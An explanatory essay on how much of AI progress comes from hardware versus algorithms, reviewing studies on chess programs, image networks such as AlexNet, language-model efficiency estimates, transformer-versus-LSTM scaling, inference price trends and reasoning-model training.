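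Estimates of how many rating points a chess program gains from a doubling of speed vary widely. Levy and Newborn, two writers on computer chess, estimated in 1991 that a program needed six times the speed to look one move further ahead, and tests from the 1970s suggested that the extra move was worth about 200 points. Together these figures imply 77 points per doubling, in which case hardware would explain three quarters of the progress. But when a Swedish rating list switched in 2008 to computers with twice the speed, four times as many processor cores and a better operating system, ratings rose by only 120 points on average. After Grace subtracted the effects of the cores and the operating system, between 0 and 30 points remained for the doubled speed. At 15 points per doubling, hardware would explain about 15 percent of the progress. Grace acknowledged that her estimate of roughly half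 was a judgment from noisy evidence.

She also warned that people tend to report on the fields where algorithms have improved most. For example, in a regular competition for programs that solve logic problems, which used the same computers in 2007 and 2009, the time needed for a typical industrial or handcrafted problem fell by 13 percent a year. But a researcher who picked his examples afterwards could point to a problem that took half an hour in 1994 and about a tenth of a second in 1996.

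The production-planning problem that Luke Muehlhauser cited is another such example. Its total speed-up was 43 million, with a factor of about 1,000 from processors and 43,000 from algorithms. Because the two factors multiply, it is fairer to compare them by counting doublings, of which processors supplied ten and algorithms about fifteen. Even that ratio of algorithmic to hardware gains is above Grace's range, and she thought the mathematician who presented the example had very likely chosen it for its large speed-up.

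Later tests outside machine learning gave results close to her overall conclusion. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that ran 2019 logic solvers on 1999 computers, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems.

Grace's data on machine learning were mostly records of accuracy, which didn't separate the effects of hardware from those of algorithms. The records showed slowing progress over recent decades and a recent improvement in some vision tasks. She quoted a 2013 email in which Yann LeCun explained why Hinton's team won the ImageNet competition with an error of 15 percent when everyone else had 25. He said they used his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks, and credited their success to a very efficient GPU implementation.

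### Twenty million times more computation

That winning network, AlexNet, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). In 2024, Ho and colleagues assumed about 10²⁵ FLOP for a leading language model, roughly 20 million times as much.

Nvidia's published chip speeds allow a rough split of this growth. AlexNet's two GPUs were GTX 580 gaming cards, each capable of about 1.6 trillion 32-bit operations a second. The H100, from 2022, manages about 67 trillion. Its special circuits for matrix multiplication raise this to about 990 trillion if the numbers have only 16 bits. If a 10²⁵ FLOP training run used H100s, the growth divides like this:

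| Source of the growth | Factor |
|---|---|
| Faster 32-bit arithmetic on each chip | 42 |
| 16-bit numbers and circuits for matrix multiplication | 15 |
| More chips running for longer | 34,000 |

The last factor is what remains after dividing by the other two, so it includes any change in how fully the developers used their chips.

Chips also became more expensive, so the table understates the role of money. Peter Barnett used a figure in which the computing power a dollar could buy grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, or about 23 over twelve years. If that figure leaves out the switch to 16-bit numbers, the total is closer to 350. Depending on which total is right, spending on a single training run must have grown by a factor of between 60,000 and 900,000.

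Lower precision helped because a 16-bit multiplier takes up much less of a chip than a 32-bit one, and because memory can deliver twice as many 16-bit numbers in the same time. Researchers first had to find out that neural networks tolerate the rounding, so the improvement did not come purely from hardware. Programs that train with 16-bit numbers usually also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small adjustments aren't rounded away, much as IBM's team kept precise hidden values for TrueNorth.

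Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which the company began using in 2015, took specialisation further. The first version had a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers for 8-bit numbers. Each multiplier held one weight and passed its result directly to a neighbour, which added its own product, so the chip rarely had to access memory during a multiplication. This version could only do inference. Later versions use 16-bit numbers and can also train networks, and Nvidia added similar circuits to its GPUs in 2017.

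All of these are silicon chips that do digital arithmetic. Quantum and optical processors did not contribute measurably to the growth in training computation, nor did spiking and analog in-memory chips, which are also made of silicon. Optical fibres did help by carrying data between the machines in large clusters.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found much the same pattern in the early years. The computation used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000 between 2012 and 2018, which is about 18 doublings. Moore's law, at two years per doubling, accounts for three of them. Hernandez and Brown attributed the rest to spending and parallelization, because a team needs both the money for a thousand chips and a way to divide the work among them. Dividing the work depends partly on algorithms.

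The growth in computation that researchers credit for progress, then, came mostly from companies buying more chips. A new machine that was a thousand times faster at the same price would add about ten doublings of computation per dollar at once, probably more than faster chips and lower precision had added in twelve years.

### Training AlexNet again

Hernandez and Brown mainly asked how much less computation a newer algorithm needs to match an older one, a factor called the algorithmic efficiency gain. Their target was AlexNet's accuracy, which meant including the right label among five guesses for 79.1 percent of the ImageNet test photographs. They then trained networks published after 2012 and counted the operations each used to reach it.

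EfficientNet-b0, the best network of 2019, needed 1/44 of the computation AlexNet did. It made about four passes through the training photographs instead of 90, and each pass took half the computation. This is equivalent to halving the required computation every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made the same training about 11 times cheaper. Hernandez and Brown credited the reduction in computation to several inventions, including the shortcut connections that Kaiming He's team introduced.

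The figure of 44 would have been 30 if AlexNet's inventors had stopped training it after 62 passes through the data, when it had already reached 78.8 percent accuracy. The figure also depends on a change Hernandez and Brown made to how the size of the newer networks' training steps shrank over time, which often made those networks look two to four times as efficient at reaching this target.

They still thought the method underestimated the contribution of algorithms, because it leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier methods, which might have needed an enormous amount of computation to reach the same accuracy.

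Erdil and Besiroglu showed that the measured contribution of algorithms depends heavily on the accuracy chosen as the target. They estimated that the computation needed to label 60 percent of photographs correctly on the first guess halved every 7.7 months. For 84 percent it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88 percent in less than one month. An old network can reach an easy target with more computation but may never reach a hard one, so the apparent contribution of algorithms rises from little to almost everything as the target gets harder.

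Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to more than a hundred published networks so that they didn't have to choose a target accuracy. The formula predicts a network's accuracy from its computation, training data and year of publication, and they counted the effect of the year as progress in algorithms. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months on average, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 25 months.

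How much credit computation and algorithms each get depends on which is counted first, because each makes the other more useful. Suppose an old network labels 60 percent of photographs correctly. A better algorithm alone raises this to 72 percent, more computation alone raises it to 66 percent, and both together raise it to 84 percent. If the algorithm is counted first, it gets credit for 12 percentage points and computation gets 12. If computation is counted first, it gets 6 and the algorithm gets 18. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the two orders, which gives 15 points to the algorithm and 9 to computation.

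Using this method, Erdil and Besiroglu credited algorithms with 65 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to a 50-layer ResNet. For the longer step from AlexNet to a very large image transformer, they credited algorithms with 42 percent, computation with 44 percent and data with 15 percent. Computation thus mattered more in the later years, when budgets were growing fastest.

### Estimates for language models

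Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from DeepMind's formula for loss and let both parameters and training text become more effective each year. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

Between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold and the computation used in training grew about a millionfold. That is roughly 14 doublings from algorithms and 20 from computation. Ho and colleagues used the Shapley method to divide credit for the improvement in the models' predictions. They attributed 60 to 95 percent of it to more computation, in the form of larger models and more text, and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

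They were cautious about the figure of 22,000 because no pair of models in their data showed a gain anywhere near that large. The figure comes from extending a yearly rate over nine years. Newer models also tend to have both better algorithms and larger budgets, which makes the two hard to separate with any statistical fit. Whitfill argued in a 2025 note that correcting for this kind of bias might reduce the estimated gain about tenfold.

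### Taking the algorithms apart

If algorithms really became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to identify the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with ablation experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced one part of a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older version and measured how much more computation the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

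| Improvement | Saving in computation |
|---|---|
| Newer fixed function inside the neurons | 1.17 times |
| Newer way of encoding each token's position | 1.44 times |
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| Simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09 times |
| Newer schedule for shrinking the training steps | Less than 1.05 times |
| Newer rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67 times |

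None of these saves even half the computation, and together they saved less than their separate figures in the table would imply. Multiplying the figures for every part except the rule for adjusting the weights gives 3.5. But when Gundlach and colleagues replaced all those parts at once, to imitate a transformer of 2017, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the imitation. They compared replacing a single part to putting a very old engine into a new car. The car might run worse than the old car did, because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test exaggerates how much the new engine helped.

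They also compared the modern transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading kind of language network before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. At this small scale, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better training data and ways of splitting text into tokens, raised the total gain to 76-fold. The 22,000-fold gain they were looking for was nearly 300 times larger.

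The explanation they proposed is that the transformer's advantage grows with the budget. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters. They then fitted a curve to the best loss each could reach with C operations, after subtracting 1.9 for the part of the loss that no model could remove:

2017-style transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9/C^0.089

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7/C^0.067

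The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as the budget grows. Solving the two equations for equal losses gives the LSTM's disadvantage at different scales:

| Transformer's computation (FLOP) | LSTM's computation for the same loss (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |

The last row uses a computing budget that Gundlach and colleagues took as typical of notable models in 2023. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit grows with computation. The smaller inventions in the earlier table appear to save about the same proportion of computation at every scale.

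Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent improvement, a better division of the computing budget between parameters and text. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times the computation would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 rule multiplies both by about 3.2. Switching to the DeepMind rule gave a 3.7-fold gain by 2023, if developers had been following the earlier one. The switch changed neither the network's architecture nor its training algorithm, so it is close to being a better use of an old algorithm.

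Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. Measured in doublings, the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed 72 percent of this gain, the new division of the compute budget 16 percent, and everything else 12 percent. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives in ten years.

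The large total is much less certain than the small one. The experiments ran on eight GPUs, and the curves extend the results to budgets many thousands of times larger. Changing the measured difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the curves matched to the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485 to about 36,000. The team tuned both kinds of network, but few people have studied how best to enlarge an LSTM, and a better method might narrow the gap. The conclusion that the gain depends on scale is more secure, because the advantage already grew from 8 to 29 within the range the team tested.

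### A factor that belongs to both

Progress can't be divided cleanly between hardware and algorithms when the benefit of a new algorithm depends on scale. For example, a developer might start with an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP and end with a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. An LSTM would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the final model, so the total improvement is equivalent to multiplying the original computation by 1.8 billion. The extra computation supplied a factor of 1.3 million, and switching to a transformer at the start would have supplied a factor of 14. Multiplied together, these give only about 18 million, leaving a factor of 100 that can't be credited to either change alone.

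The missing factor of 100 appears only when the developer has both the transformer and the larger budget. Counted in powers of ten, algorithms account for 12 percent of the total if this shared factor is credited to computation, and 34 percent if it is credited to algorithms. No experiment can decide between these figures, because they differ only in how the shared factor is credited.

The answer also depends on the unit. Measured by loss, the same two curves give nearly the same split at either budget. The switch lowers the loss by 0.54 at the small budget and by 0.50 at the large one, about a fifth of the total reduction in each case. But the lower the loss, the more compute it takes to reduce it further, so a drop of about half a point is equivalent to multiplying compute by 14 at the small budget and by 1,400 at the large one.

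The curves also allow a rough estimate of what hardware would have achieved alone. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would have about the same loss as a 2017-style transformer trained with 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is close to the total computation in the 2017 experiments that produced the transformer. So if nobody had invented the transformer, a millionfold increase in computation would still have improved language models a great deal, but the models of 2023 might have performed only about as well as the first transformers. This estimate favors the LSTM because it counts operations and ignores how efficiently chips perform them. An LSTM has to read its training text in order, so it would have used large numbers of parallel chips less efficiently.

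Improvements that grow with scale also make algorithms appear to progress when nobody is inventing anything. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 60 percent a year even if the transformer doesn't change, while measuring against another transformer would show no progress. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that much of the steady "algorithmic progress" in earlier estimates may be the effect of growing compute.

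This supports the view that hardware matters because of the algorithms it makes useful. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a small example from Andrej Karpathy's work on the 1989 digit reader, in which a miniature transformer performed poorly when given the same computation as the original network. A researcher who had thought of the transformer in 1989 would have had good reason to abandon it. Researchers today could have similar reason to abandon methods that need more computation than anyone has tried, although Barnett's count suggests that much useful work needs only modest hardware.

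### How far the estimates disagree

Most of these estimates concern training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) instead studied the cost of using a trained language model. They collected the prices of running models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

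Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers explain part of this fall. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked at models whose weights anyone can download and run, because sellers of these models can't charge much more than the hardware costs. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year for algorithms. The trend was uneven, and on the science test the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

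Small differences between yearly rates become very large over a decade:

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Gain if it lasted ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training, images | 1.7 | 180 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training, images | 2.5 | 11,000 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, language | 2.8 | 33,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Training, language, with growing budgets | 2.1 | 1,700 |
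| Gundlach and colleagues, 2026 | Using finished language models | 3 | 59,000 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different tasks, years and budgets. The two estimates for training language models are more directly comparable, and their totals differ by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggested that better training data, better tokens, inventions they didn't test or an error in their exponents could explain the gap.

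The contribution of data is probably the least settled of these. In a large comparison of web collections, most of the older ones were within a factor of three of one another, but the researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their new collection. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026) puts data first. If they are right, part of what the older studies called algorithmic progress came from choosing better text.

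These studies suggest that both hardware and algorithms contributed to the progress. For language models, computation contributed more than algorithms by most ways of counting. For image models, the two contributions were closer, and algorithms contributed more in the first few years after AlexNet.

### Reasoning as a new use for old chips

While the price of a given score was falling, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, partly because these models now write much more before they answer. About half of the improvement on the science test was associated with this higher spending.

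Earlier language models usually answered immediately, using about the same amount of computation per token however hard the question was. Developers had some ways to use more computation, such as asking the model many times and taking the most common answer, but the gains soon leveled off.

Training for step-by-step reasoning changed this. The developer starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as problems in mathematics or programming. The model makes many attempts at each problem. If 4 of 16 attempts end in the right answer, the training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in those 4 more likely and the tokens in the other 12 less likely. Nobody has to write out the correct steps. Over many rounds, models tend to start writing longer solutions, checking their work and going back when a line of argument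 fails.

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method and reported that this method alone had raised a model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 15.6 to 71 percent. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and Berg estimated that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth about as much as using ten times the computation in the original training. Reasoning models cost more to use, however. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model in its most expensive setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

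The chips were the same as those developers already used for ordinary language models. The network was still a transformer, and backpropagation still calculated the changes to its weights. The goal of the training was new, and it created a productive use for existing hardware after training had finished.

But the method would have been of little use with the language models of 2015. A model learns from its successful attempts, so it must already be able to solve some of the problems. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts will usually succeed at least once in 16, while one that succeeds once in a million needs about a million attempts to produce one useful example. Years of growth in training computation had produced models that succeeded often enough for the method to work.
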